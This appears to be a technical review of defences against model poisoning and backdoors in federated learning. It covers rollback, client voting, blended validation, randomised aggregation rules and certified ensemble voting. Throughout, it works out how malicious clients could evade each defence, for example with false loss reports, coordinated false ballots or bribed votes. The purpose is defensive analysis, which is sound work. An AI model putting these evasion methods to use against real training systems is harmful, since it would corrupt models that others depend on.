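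FPP also gives each client a reputation, which starts at 1 and affects how often the server selects that client. FPP multiplies the reputation of every client that trained in a round by 0.85 if the server rolls the round back, and by 1.2 if the round succeeds, up to a maximum of 1. Honest clients who train alongside an attacker lose some reputation but soon recover it. With one attacker among the 12 clients, the attacker's reputation fell to about 0.05, while the honest clients stayed at 0.85 or above. When the attacker sent random noise, FPP and the trimmed mean both reached nearly 80% accuracy, but only FPP works with secure aggregation.

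The attacker in these tests sent false updates but no false losses, which would be very effective. Suppose the last approved average loss was 0.4, so the limit is 0.5. If eight honest clients report 0.4 for the new model, a ninth can trigger a rollback by reporting anything above 1.3. A loss slightly above 1.3 would not look absurd, because a model that guesses evenly among the test's six classes has a loss of about 1.8.

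The reputation rule would then penalize the wrong clients, because it lowers the reputation of clients who trained but not of those who only reported a loss. Reporting a high loss also makes a client more likely to be chosen for training.

An attacker can also use false reports to protect a poisoned model. By reporting a loss of zero, one client can hide a rise of up to 40% in every other client's loss. A patient attacker does not need to lie, because the limit moves with each approved model. Three rises of just under 25% nearly double the loss without triggering a rollback.

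The median would withstand the false reports if no more than four of the nine clients lie, and so would a trimmed mean that drops enough reports from each end. Replacing the mean is just as important when a server ranks several candidates. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, and seven honest clients give a good model 0.05 and a bad one −0.10, while three liars give the good model −1 and the bad one 1. The bad model then has the higher mean, although the good model has the higher median.

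| | Mean | Median | Mean without the three highest and three lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | −0.27 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Bad model | **0.23** | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The mean picks the bad model, and both alternatives pick the good one. However, neither alternative distinguishes dishonest clients from honest clients with unusual data, so they limit the influence of both groups.

### Clustering whole ballots

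A server doesn't have to accept or reject a whole round. In CrowdGuard, clients judge each client's model separately, so that the server can drop the poisoned ones and average the rest. It works as follows:

1. The server sends all the clients' models to every client. They run inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of the processor whose contents the device's owner can't read. This keeps a client from studying other clients' models to learn about their data.
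2. Each validator feeds its own data through every model and through the previous global model. It records how the outputs of each layer differ and compares these differences with those of its own model, which it assumes is clean.
3. Statistical tests look for models that stand out. If they find any, the validator splits the models into two groups, rejects the smaller group and tests the rest again.
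4. Each validator sends the server a ballot, with an accept or reject for every model.
5. The server sorts the ballots into two clusters and throws away the smaller one.
6. It adopts the most common ballot in the larger cluster as the verdict on all the models.

The protected environment guarantees that validators run the right program, but a malicious client can still produce a false ballot by feeding that program false data. CrowdGuard therefore assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

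Steps 5 and 6 replace a separate majority vote on each model, because such a vote fails easily when the honest majority is small. In the main test, nine of 20 clients were malicious. Rejecting a poisoned model by majority took 11 votes, so all 11 honest clients had to vote against it. Rieger and colleagues compared ways of counting the same ballots. The table gives the percentage of poisoned models that each method rejected.

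| Ballots | Majority on each model | Clustering only | Most common ballot only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liars accept everything; one honest client misses one poisoned model | 89 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| Liars accept everything; two honest clients each miss one | 78 | 78 | 0 | 100 |
| Some liars accept everything, others reject everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In the second row, the nine correct ballots tie with nine identical false ones, so choosing the most common ballot can fail completely. Clustering prevents this by removing the false ballots first. In the third row, clustering alone leaves some false ballots in the larger group, but too few to be the most common.

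Attackers could combine two tricks that these tests tried only separately. One malicious client sends a ballot that is wrong about every model, which puts it in a cluster by itself. The other eight send identical ballots that are correct except for a vote to accept one poisoned model, so these ballots fall in the same cluster as the honest ones. If four of the 11 honest clients each make a different mistake, only seven correct ballots remain, and the eight false ones win. CrowdGuard's protection therefore depends on honest clients agreeing almost perfectly.

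In experiments on CIFAR-10, CrowdGuard rejected every poisoned model and no clean ones, both when 45% of 20 clients were malicious and when 49% of 100 were. The only exception was the first round of training from random parameters, when it accepted every model, including the poisoned ones, but the backdoor did not take hold.

CrowdGuard also worked when data differed greatly between clients. In one test, each of ten clients had images from a single class that no other client had, and four of the clients were malicious. CrowdGuard identified those four and no others. In another test, all 20 clients were honest and 40% of them had mostly the same kind of image. CrowdGuard rejected none of the 20.

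The server ignores any ballot in the smaller cluster, whether it is false or honest but unusual. This does little harm to an honest client. Its ballot doesn't affect that round's verdict, but its training can still contribute because the other clients' ballots decide whether its model counts.

### Validating blends of several clients' updates

Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), in *FLShield*, see a problem with both of these approaches. Validators who check only the combined model may have to reject every round, while validators who check individual models might reconstruct other clients' data from them. FLShield sends out blends of several updates instead:

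1. For each client, the server builds a blend from 25% of that client's update and 75% of an average of the others. Updates that point in a similar direction count for more in this average, and those that point the opposite way don't count at all. In large systems, the server can sort the updates into clusters and use each cluster's average as the blend.
2. Validators report, for each blend and each class, how much the blend lowers the loss compared with the previous global model.
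3. The server fills in values for classes a validator has too few images of, then discards reports that look very different from the rest.
4. For each blend, it averages the remaining reports class by class and takes the lowest class value as the score.
5. It keeps the better half of the blends and averages the individual updates behind them, after shortening any that are too long.

Taking the lowest per-class value helps against attacks that target one class. When Kabir and colleagues averaged over the classes instead, the share of poisoned updates that FLShield caught fell from 100% to about 74–81%.

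The final model then recognised 73% of the images in the attacked class, compared with 84% under the normal rule.

Reporting each class separately also helps the server tell a liar from an honest client with unusual data. Kabir and colleagues tested this with clothing images, where half of each client's images came from one class. A single overall figure for each blend would have depended on which class the validator had most of. With separate figures, reports from validators with different main classes were hardly further apart than reports from validators with the same main class (average distances of 0.0128 and 0.0126), so a false report stands out. The method corrects for how common each class is but not for what its images look like, so an honest client whose photographs of cars were all taken at night might still send an unusual report.

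In the main tests, 40% of clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, they tried to make the model label cars as trucks. The final model recognised 51% of cars under plain averaging and 81% to 84% with FLShield, about as many as when the server knew which updates to remove.

Kabir and colleagues also tested two kinds of lying validator. One kind searched for false reports that would pass the filter and still get poisoned blends into the better half. The other started from true reports and changed them as little as possible. FLShield caught all the poisoned updates in seven of the eight combinations of validator, training attack and blending method. In the eighth, it caught 90%, and the backdoor worked only 2.5% of the time. Without the filter in step 3, FLShield caught only 10% of the poisoned updates, and the model recognised 16% of cars.

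A backdoor that doesn't show up on honest data could in principle pass these checks. In one experiment, poisoned blends reached the better half when the attacker used very few backdoored images in each training batch. But with four per batch, the backdoor worked only 3% of the time, even under plain averaging. This is good evidence that this particular backdoor can't both pass the checks and work reliably, though a more efficient one might need fewer images.

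FLShield always discards half of the blends, so it loses many honest updates when few clients are malicious.

### Scoring updates on other clients' data

Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *SLVR*, let the server use clients' data without seeing it. Clients split their updates and some of their training examples into random-looking pieces and send the pieces to several computers. No piece reveals anything by itself, but the computers can work together to test one client's model on another client's data. This is called *secure multi-party computation*. The procedure for $m$ clients, $m_c$ of them malicious, is:

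1. The computers draw a committee of $2m_c + 1$ clients for each client, so that most of the committee must be honest.
2. They measure how much the client's model improves accuracy on each committee member's data, compared with the previous global model.
3. They sort these scores, drop the $m_c/2$ highest and the $m_c/2$ lowest, and average the rest.
4. They keep the best-scoring updates, dropping a fraction $m_c/m$ of the total, and also exclude any update that is much longer than the median.

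Malicious clients can't report false scores directly, but they can supply false examples. To be safe, Choi and colleagues tested stronger attackers, who could set the scores themselves. Every malicious committee member gave malicious clients the best possible score, 1, and honest clients the worst, −1. Choi and colleagues prove that no other false scores would help the attackers more.

With 10 of 100 clients malicious, SLVR reached 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 500 rounds of this attack, compared with 77% to 78% under simpler attacks. Four other checks, which look only at an update's size or direction, ended with 12% to 29% accuracy under attacks tailored to them. On handwritten digits, SLVR reached 97% and the best of the others reached 96.5%. With 20 malicious clients, SLVR still reached 72% on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 rounds. All these attacks were meant to lower overall accuracy, so the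 results provide little evidence about backdoors. Kabir and colleagues found that scoring by accuracy instead of loss let many poisoned updates through in their attack on a single class.

The trimming in step 3 protects less well than taking the median would. With 20 malicious clients, each committee has 41 members, and the computers drop the ten highest and ten lowest scores. About 12% of random committees contain more than ten malicious clients, so some of their false scores survive the trimming. If there are 12, two scores of 1 remain among the 21 that count, which can raise a poisoned update's average by about 0.1, enough to hide moderate damage. The median of all 41 scores would stay within the range of the honest scores, since at most 20 members can be malicious.

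Choi and colleagues also tested what happens when honest clients' data change. They began with 100 clients who had handwritten digits, then repeatedly switched 20 of them to photographs of house numbers or added 20 new clients with such photographs. The size-based checks rejected the new updates as too large. SLVR adapted because the clients' new data became part of its test. However, Choi and colleagues had switched off SLVR's length check for this experiment, so they did not show that the full version, which withstood the attacks, also adapts.

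Trimming can also discard the scores of honest newcomers. If 20% of clients have house-number data, a committee of 21 includes about four of them. They may be the only members to score a house-number model highly, and dropping the five highest scores would remove all of theirs. SLVR doesn't try to distinguish a dishonest client's extreme score from that of a client with rare data.

### Rewarding honest votes

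Some schemes are designed to make lying unprofitable. In *PoFEL*, Li, Hu and Wang (2023) consider a group of servers that each combine updates from nearby clients and share the results on a blockchain, a record that they maintain jointly. Each round, the servers vote for the one whose model is closest to the overall average. The winner records the round and collects a reward, though it doesn't supply the global model. A server might bribe others for their votes to get this reward. Li and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the servers can be bribed.

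Each voter also predicts what share of the votes every server will get. A formula known as the *Bayesian truth serum* then gives the voter a score:

$$\log\frac{x_v}{y_v} + \sum_j x_j \log\frac{p_j}{x_j}$$

Here $v$ is the server the voter chose, $x_j$ is the share of votes that server $j$ received, $p_j$ is this voter's prediction for $j$, and $y_j$ is the geometric mean of all voters' predictions for $j$. The first part rewards votes for a choice that is more popular than predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions. Voters with higher scores over recent rounds get more weight in later votes.

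Suppose seven of ten voters honestly choose A and three bribed ones choose B. Under Li and colleagues' procedure, each voter predicts that its own choice will get a large share of the votes, say 90%, and divides the rest equally among the other nine candidates. The honest voters score 0.25 and the bribed ones −0.59, so the bribed voters lose influence.

But a bribed voter can choose B and still predict that A will win. If all three do this, B becomes much more popular than predicted. The bribed voters now score 2.48 and the honest ones −1.06, so the formula gives the dishonest votes more weight.

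Catching false votes is simpler in this case because all the servers receive the same models and can compute the same average. Any of them can therefore work out the correct vote, and a server that votes differently can't blame unusual data. In BaFFLe, CrowdGuard and FLShield, by contrast, the correct vote depends on data that only the voter can see.

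## Choosing by the worst case or at random

The schemes described so far choose among candidates using evidence from trusted data or clients' votes. A server that has neither can still choose among several rules for aggregating the updates by working out how attackers would respond. The choice is then a game in which the server picks a rule, the attackers pick an attack, and the accuracy lost depends on both.

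### A game with two rules and two attacks

Suppose the server has two rules and the attackers have two attacks. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Rule B | 10 | 30 | **30** |

If the server always uses the same rule and the attackers know it, they use the attack that causes the larger loss. The server's best choice for the worst case is therefore B, which never loses more than 30 points.

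The server can lower its expected loss by drawing the rule at random. If it draws A with probability $p$, it expects to lose

$$40p + 10(1-p) = 10 + 30p \quad\text{under attack 1,}$$
$$10p + 30(1-p) = 30 - 20p \quad\text{under attack 2.}$$

The first loss rises with $p$ and the second falls. Both are 22 points at $p = 0.4$, so the attackers can't gain by switching attacks there. An even draw ($p = 0.5$) loses 25 points under attack 1 and 20 under attack 2. Its worst-case loss of 25 is higher than the 22 at $p = 0.4$ but lower than the 30 from always using B.

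No other probabilities for choosing between these two rules can guarantee an average loss below 22 points, because if the attackers use attack 1 in 40% of rounds and attack 2 in the rest, the server loses 22 points on average whichever rule it uses.

The server should draw the rule only after the updates have arrived. If the attackers learn the result of the draw before they send their updates, they can use attack 1 against A and attack 2 against B. A server that draws A 40% of the time then loses 34 points on average, which is worse than always using B. If the server could recognise the attack before choosing, it would lose only 10 points each time. Servers that pick the rule whose result scores best on trusted data aim to achieve this.

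### What one bad round can cost

The 22-point loss is an average, and the server can still lose 40 points in a single round. If the attackers use attack 1 every time, the server loses 40 points in two rounds out of five and 10 points in the others. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one 40-point loss is more than 99%.

Whether the random choice is better depends on how the losses combine. If honest training quickly repairs the damage, the average loss is a reasonable guide. But if the model can recover from a 30-point loss and not a 40-point one, the server should always use B.

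A backdoor attack may need to succeed only once. If the server picks at random each round from four equally likely rules, and one of them lets the backdoor in, an attacker who tries in five rounds has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Random choice offers little protection in this case unless later training removes the backdoor.

### Drawing from rules the attackers know

In *MixTailor*, Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022) proposed drawing an aggregation rule from a pool in each round, with equal chances, after the clients send their updates. They assume that the attackers know every rule in the pool and see every honest client's gradient, but don't know which rule will be drawn.

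The method relies on the rules having different weaknesses. In the main tests, the malicious clients sent the average honest gradient multiplied by $-\varepsilon$. A small $\varepsilon$, such as 0.1, can defeat Krum because the reversed gradient is short enough to lie near honest ones. A large $\varepsilon$, such as 10, targets the coordinate-wise median by putting all malicious values on the wrong side of the honest ones.

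Suppose an attack breaks $q$ of the $M$ rules. Let $g$ be the least progress that any unbroken rule makes in the right direction, and $h$ the most harm that a broken one does. On average, a round then makes progress of at least

$$\frac{M-q}{M}\,g - \frac{q}{M}\,h.$$

This is positive if

$$\frac{M}{q} > 1 + \frac{h}{g}.$$

For example, if a broken rule does three times as much harm as an unbroken one does good, choosing at random does more good than harm on average only when the attack breaks fewer than a quarter of the rules. Adding rules helps only if they withstand attacks that break the existing ones. Adding near-copies of Krum would make an attack on Krum more effective, because the server would draw a vulnerable rule more often.

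Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues used a pool of 64 rules from only four families: Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Bulyan. Bulyan selects updates with a rule such as Krum, then averages the values closest to the median for each parameter. Two of the 12 clients were malicious. On handwritten digits, MixTailor came within about 1 point of the accuracy the server would get by averaging only the honest gradients, for both $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 10$.

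As expected from the game, MixTailor always did better than the worst rule in its pool and worse than the best. Removing Bulyan from the pool raised accuracy by about 2 points, while removing the geometric median lowered it. Different rules can also share weaknesses. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the median failed for both the small and the large $\varepsilon$.

A stronger attacker tried four values of $\varepsilon$ in every round and used the most harmful one. The final accuracies on handwritten digits were:

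| Server | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Averages only the honest gradients | 97.6–97.7 |
| MixTailor | 91.8–92.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 85–87 |
| Krum | 83–85 |

This comparison favours MixTailor. Against Krum or the median, the attacker tested each $\varepsilon$ on the rule the server would use. Against MixTailor, it tested each on one rule drawn at random from the pool, to keep the amount of computation similar. An attacker who knows the pool would instead look for the $\varepsilon$ that does the most harm on average over all 64 rules, which takes 256 trials per round. At the average running time that Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues report, about 5 milliseconds per rule, this adds up to 1.3 seconds per round, or about 18 hours for the 50,000-round training run. Searching over a few values of $\varepsilon$ is therefore not hard, although they are right that it is hard to find the best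 possible attack on many rules at once.

MixTailor is also slower than its "free lunch" heading suggests. An average round took about twice as long as one with Krum and more than 30 times as long as one with the median, because MixTailor's pool of aggregation rules includes slow ones.

Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues did not design MixTailor to stop backdoors. They also analyze only cases where a single round can't change accuracy much, and leave open how to handle an attacker who can do serious damage in one round.

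### Hiding the rules as well

In *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues studied what happens when the server hides the pool as well as the draw. They call a server *white-box* if the attackers know its rules and *black-box* if they don't.

Their server can give the rules different probabilities. With the same $g$ and $h$ as before, let $P$ be the total probability of the rules that withstand an attack. The random choice makes progress on average if

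$$P > \frac{h}{h+g}.$$

With equal probabilities, this is the same condition as MixTailor's.

The condition ensures only that the average step points in roughly the right direction. In Zhao and colleagues' convergence theorem, an error remains no matter how long training runs, unless all the honest clients have the same kind of data. The error is proportional to the average weakness of the rules and to how much the honest clients' data differ.

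They tested the idea with 200 clients, using handwritten characters and CIFAR-10 photographs. The server drew 20% of the clients in each round, and between 2.5% and 10% of all clients were malicious. The four rules were the median, the trimmed mean, Bulyan and a version of Krum that averages ten updates. The malicious clients used some simpler attacks and two that shift the average honest update in a harmful direction, by an amount chosen to suit each rule.

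The study compared four kinds of server:

- *Fixed*: the attackers know the rule and use the version of the attack made for it.
- *Openly random*: the attackers know the pool and use the version that does the most damage overall.
- *Secretly random*: the server draws with equal chances from a pool that the attackers don't know.
- *Similarity-weighted*: the pool is also secret, but the server favours rules whose results resemble an update that it computes on its own trusted data.

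Against the tailored attacks, the similarity-weighted server lost the least accuracy, followed by the secretly random one. Both did better than the fixed and openly random servers, which Zhao and colleagues do not rank against each other. The order held with up to 1,000 clients and with different amounts of skew in the clients' data. Against the simpler attacks, fixed and random servers did about equally well.

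The server that weights its random choice by similarity does better because it has trusted data, so its advantage is not evidence that secrecy helps. Suppose three aggregation rules each produce an update with a similarity of 0.8 to the trusted one, and a fourth, broken rule produces an update with a similarity of 0.1. Choosing a rule with probability proportional to similarity selects the broken one 4% of the time, compared with 25% when all four are equally likely.

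The tests were also fairly mild. When 2.5% of clients are malicious, that is only five clients, and about a third of rounds include none of them. At 10%, an average round has four malicious clients out of 40.

Even then, an occasional round can include more malicious clients than a rule can handle. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that a rule's robustness condition applies to the clients in each round, not the whole population. Bulyan's guarantee, for instance, covers at most nine malicious clients out of 40. If 20 of the 200 clients are malicious and the server draws 40 per round, it will draw ten or more malicious clients in about one round in 700.

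### How much of the benefit comes from secrecy

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a black-box server reduces the worst damage from a maximum to an expected value. Let $\alpha_{i,j}$ be the damage that attack $i$ does to rule $j$. If the attackers know the pool and its probabilities, they can choose the attack with the highest average damage. If they don't, their choice of attack is itself a draw from some distribution, and

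$$\mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbb{E}_j[\alpha_{i,j}] \;\le\; \max_i\,\mathbb{E}_j[\alpha_{i,j}].$$

The inequality is true because an average is never larger than the maximum. The two sides are equal if the attackers happen to choose the most harmful attack, so secrecy doesn't lower the guaranteed cap and helps only if they choose a less harmful one.

The game above shows how much each part can contribute. The last column assumes that attackers who know nothing use the two attacks equally often.

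| Server's choice | Attackers know the rules and probabilities | Attackers know nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 30 | 20 |
| A or B with equal chances | 25 | 22.5 |
| A with probability 0.4 | 22 | 22 |

An even draw reduces the loss from 30 to 25 if the attackers know about it, and to 22.5 if they don't. With the best probabilities, secrecy makes no difference, because both attacks do the same damage. Secrecy helps most when the server always uses B, where it lowers the loss to 20, the lowest in the table. The loss stays that low only until the attackers find out which rule the server uses.

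Zhao and colleagues accept that attackers could identify a hidden fixed rule by trying different attacks, so they recommend random draws. However, attackers can also learn about a hidden pool, and the study didn't test any attackers that try to do so.

### What successive models reveal

Clients need the global model to train, so the server can't hide it from them. In the study's setting with 20 malicious clients, at least one of them receives the new model in more than 99% of rounds. The attackers can share what they receive to see how the model changed in almost every round.

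Attackers can sometimes infer the server's aggregation rule from the change in the global model. The original version of Krum uses one client's update unchanged, so if the change equals an update that a malicious client sent, the server probably used Krum. For other rules, the attackers can estimate the honest updates from their own data, apply each well-known rule to these estimates and compare the results with the actual change. The estimates will contain errors, but the attackers can combine evidence from many rounds.

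If the server draws from four rules with equal chances, the chance that at least one has not come up after 20 rounds is only about 1%, so attackers who can recognise the rules would soon know the whole pool. They still couldn't predict the next draw, so the server would be openly random rather than secretly random. In the example with an even draw, this would raise its loss from 22.5 to 25 points, still below the 30 points of always using B.

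The attackers may not need to identify the rules. They could try each attack for a few rounds and continue with the one that does the most damage. *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an existing attack that learns in a more elaborate way. The attackers use the server's successive updates to estimate what the training data look like, then build a simulation of the whole system. In the simulation, they develop an attack by *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error in which a program learns to choose actions that earn high rewards.

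### Training a defence against simulated attackers

A server can prepare in the same way. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, train a defence in a simulation before the real training begins. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. Here the server moves first, and simulated attackers learn the most harmful response. The method has four steps:

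1. The server starts with a small set of real examples, 100 handwritten digits or 200 photographs in the tests. It uses a generative model to produce more, which serve as the simulated clients' data.
2. It simulates training under many types of attack. The defence is a neural network that takes the current global model as input and outputs three settings. These control the aggregation rule and a clean-up step that the server applies to the finished model to remove backdoors.
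3. During the first part of the real training, 50 rounds for the digits and 100 for the photographs, the server continues to adjust this network to the attack it actually faces.
4. At the end, it applies the clean-up step to the final model.

The defence therefore doesn't have to work well against every attack from the start, as long as a little adjustment makes it work. With $\theta$ for the defence's parameters, the aim is

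$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[J\big(\theta + \eta\hat\nabla J,\; \phi^*_\xi,\; \xi\big)\Big].$$

Here $\xi$ is a type of attack, $\phi^*_\xi$ is the most harmful attack of that type, and $J$ is the server's total reward, which is higher when the model's loss is lower. The term $\theta + \eta\hat\nabla J$ is the defence after one step of adjustment. The server thus prepares for the worst attack within each type but averages over the types, using probabilities it must set itself.

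Li and colleagues tested a simpler version on CIFAR-10, training it only against fixed attacks. They compared it with FLTrust alone and with FLTrust plus NeuroClip, a clean-up step that limits how strongly a model's neurons can respond. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 500 rounds, with the backdoor's success rate in brackets. With ten classes, chance would give a success rate of about 10%.

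| Attack | FLTrust | FLTrust and NeuroClip | Trained defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 (11) | 71 (11) | 71 (10) |
| Reversed updates and a simple backdoor | 69 (100) | 68 (3) | 69 (0) |
| Backdoor trigger split among clients | 70 (80) | 66 (99) | 67 (28) |
| Tailored updates and a split trigger | 70 (76) | 60 (84) | 69 (21) |

The trained defence does well against mixed attacks, which often defeat a combination of separate defences. However, its simulated training had included each of the individual attacks, though not the mixtures.

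Li and colleagues also tested the defence against attacks that were missing from the simulation. When trained only against attackers that learn, it did almost as well against an unfamiliar fixed attack as a version trained on that attack. But a defence trained only on fixed attacks adapted slowly to a learning attacker on the digits, and failed to adapt on the photographs. It therefore seems important to include learning attackers in the simulation.

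Backdoors were harder to defend against. When the server didn't know the trigger, the backdoor still worked nearly 50% of the time at the end of training. Results improved when the server tried to reconstruct the trigger and the clients' data during training. But reconstructing clients' images from their updates conflicts with the purpose of federated learning, even though Li and colleagues blur the reconstructions. It also requires access to individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

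The method mainly assumes that future attacks will resemble the simulated ones. Li and colleagues prove that the defence's performance against a new attack differs from its average performance in simulation by at most a certain distance between that attack and the simulated ones. This distance is measured over entire training histories, so small differences in each round can add up over hundreds of rounds until the bound is too loose to be useful.

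The simulated attackers also base their actions only on the current global model, whereas real ones may remember earlier rounds. And because the server stops adjusting the defence after a fixed number of rounds, an attacker could wait until then to attack or switch to a different attack, leaving the defence adapted to the attacker's earlier behaviour.

### Learning which rule to use

*FedStrategist*, by Haque, Kamal and Hossain, learns during the real training and needs no simulated attackers. It treats the choice among the mean, the median and Krum as a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward only for the one it picked. In each round:

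1. The server computes three numbers from the clients' updates: how much their lengths vary, how similar their directions are on average, and the length of their mean.
2. For each rule, it predicts a reward from these numbers, then adds a bonus that is larger if it has little experience with that rule in similar conditions.
3. It uses the rule with the highest total.
4. It measures the new model's accuracy on its own validation data and updates its predictions for that rule.

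The reward is

$$R_t = (\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}) - \lambda C_j,$$

where $C_j$ is a cost for using rule $j$. Haque and colleagues set it to 0.1 for the mean, 0.4 for the median and 0.8 for Krum.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, five of them malicious. In the loud attack, malicious clients sent updates five times too long. In the stealth attack, they matched the average length of the honest updates. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

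| Skew in clients' data | Attack | Mean | Median | Krum | FedStrategist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Loud | 20.2 | 27.4 | 10.0 | **28.7** |
| Moderate | Stealth | **39.4** | 33.3 | 21.4 | 38.8 |
| Very mild | Loud | 43.3 | **44.4** | 40.0 | 44.3 |

FedStrategist was the best or nearly the best in all three cases, and no fixed rule was. But these numbers contradict some of the paper's explanations. Haque and colleagues say that Krum is clearly the best rule in the third case and that FedStrategist learns to follow it, yet Krum had the lowest accuracy of all.

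They also describe $\lambda$ as a setting for risk, with higher values making the server more cautious. But in the formula, a higher $\lambda$ reduces the reward for choosing the robust rules, which should make the server less cautious. If accuracy is measured from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the median has to improve accuracy by 15 percentage points more than the mean does in a single round to earn the same reward. In the tests, the setting made hardly any difference. Under the stealth attack, the server chose the mean in 92% of rounds at the lowest $\lambda$ and in 94% at the three higher values.

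Haque and colleagues say the model produced by the mean in the stealth test was compromised despite its high accuracy, but they report no measurement of hidden damage. The attack may instead have been weak. The loud attack scales up an honest update without changing its direction. If the stealth attack also keeps that direction, its updates are close to honest ones.

*FedStrategist* assumes that when the three numbers look the same as before, the same rule will work again. An attacker can make this assumption false by changing the attack while keeping the numbers similar, and the server will detect the change only after it has used the wrong rule. The rewards also depend on accuracy on clean examples, so a rule that lets in a well-hidden backdoor can keep earning high rewards.

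The choice is also predictable, because the server always takes the rule with the highest total. If attackers can estimate that total, they can prepare for the rule before it is used. In the two-rule game, the server then loses 40 points with A and 30 with B. Choosing the rule at random, while favoring those that have earned higher rewards, would make it harder for attackers to prepare.

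## Keeping all the models and voting on each prediction

A server that picks its aggregation rules at random still produces a single global model, which one bad round can damage. The server can avoid choosing a model by dividing the clients into groups, training a separate global model with each group and keeping all of them. When a new input arrives, every model predicts a label, and the server returns the label with the most votes.

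Clients don't send votes or scores in this scheme, so a malicious client can affect the result only through the models it helped to train. In LiD-FL, by contrast, every malicious client votes on every candidate. Honest clients in the model-voting scheme also don't have to recognise a backdoored model, because the other models only have to outvote it.

### How many malicious clients it takes to change an answer

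To form FLCert's non-overlapping groups, Cao and colleagues hash each client's user ID into a group number. The same ID always gives the same number, and clients can't change their IDs after registering, so each malicious client stays in one group and can corrupt at most one model. The groups train separately, by federated averaging or any other method, with fixed random seeds. A group without malicious clients therefore produces the same model whatever happens in the other groups.

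Suppose that, with only honest clients, $n_y$ models vote for label $y$ and $n_z$ vote for the runner-up $z$. Malicious clients do the most damage if each is in a different group and each of those groups switches its vote from $y$ to $z$. After $m$ such switches, $y$ still wins if

$$n_y - m > n_z + m, \quad\text{that is,}\quad m < \frac{n_y - n_z}{2}.$$

For example, suppose 21 models cast 15 votes for "7", four for "1" and two for other digits. Five malicious clients can switch at most five votes from "7" to "1", which makes the count 10 to 9, so the answer is still "7". Six could make it 9 to 10, but only if they are in six different groups whose models would otherwise all have voted for "7".

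If the gap is an even number, malicious clients can force a tie, which FLCert resolves in favour of the label that comes first in a fixed order. Cao and colleagues call the largest number of malicious clients that cannot change the answer its *certified security level*:

$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Here $t$ is 1 if $z$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. They prove that guaranteeing a higher level requires assumptions about how the groups train.

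The calculation also works in reverse, starting from the votes of models that may already be poisoned, which are the only votes a real server has. If the vote is 15 to 4 and at most five clients are malicious, replacing those clients with honest ones would not have changed the answer. The answer can still be wrong, because honestly trained models also make mistakes.

Levine and Feizi (2020) had already used this kind of count in *Deep Partition Aggregation* to protect centralised training. They split the training examples among the models, so each poisoned example affects only one model. In federated learning, one malicious client can poison all of its examples, so Cao and colleagues split up the clients instead.

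The guarantee also covers backdoors. If too few models are poisoned to change the vote, an image with the attacker's trigger gets the same label as it would from clean models. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this helps only if the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data. Small triggers rarely fool such models, and in tests FLCert's guaranteed accuracy was about the same with and without them.

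### Random groups that overlap

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* introduced this approach under the name *ensemble federated learning*. Its groups consist of $k$ clients drawn at random, so one client can belong to several groups and corrupt several models. If $m$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, the share of all possible groups that contain none of them is

$$r = \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

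In the worst case, every other group switches its vote from $y$ to $z$. If $p_y$ and $p_z$ are the shares of the vote that the two labels get from all possible groups of honest clients, the answer is safe when

$$p_y - p_z > 2(1 - r).$$

The left side is never more than 1, so even a unanimous vote is safe only if more than half of the groups are clean. One test used smartphone movement data from 30 people, with clients in groups of two. Eight malicious clients leave 53% of the possible pairs clean, and nine leave 48%. In the test, the method could guarantee nothing once nine clients were malicious.

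With 30 clients there are 435 pairs, and the server can train a model for each. With 1,000 clients and groups of ten, there are too many groups for that, so the server trains a random sample of the models and estimates the vote shares, which weakens the protection somewhat. In the test on handwritten digits, the server trained 500 models. Even if all 500 agree on an image, the estimate is cautious, so it guarantees the answer against only 60 malicious clients, while exact shares would guarantee it against 66.

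A small sample can make the guarantee useless. Cao and colleagues also tried random groups on CIFAR-10 photographs with only 20 models. At the confidence level they require, even a unanimous vote of 20 models shows only that at least 45% of all possible models would agree. That is less than half, so the method could not guarantee any answer.

Non-overlapping groups need no estimate, and they did better when few clients were malicious. Random groups can tolerate slightly more malicious clients in extreme cases, because some of those clients end up in the same groups. With 1,000 clients and 500 models trained by about two clients each, a unanimous vote is safe against about 270 malicious clients if the groups are random and about 250 if they don't overlap.

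### Certified accuracy

The *certified accuracy* at $m$ malicious clients is the share of test inputs that the models together label correctly and whose certified security level is at least $m$. If 90 of 100 test images get the right label, but only 70 of those have a level of 5 or more, the certified accuracy at five malicious clients is 70%. No attack by five clients can push accuracy on the 100 images below 70%. Measuring accuracy under particular attacks can't guarantee this, because someone may find a better attack.

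On handwritten digits with 1,000 clients, the 2021 method reached a certified accuracy of 88% with 20 malicious clients. FLCert with 500 non-overlapping groups reached 81% with 100 malicious clients when all clients had the same kind of data, and 74% when their data differed moderately. Ordinary federated averaging has a certified accuracy of zero with a single malicious client, because that client can control the average.

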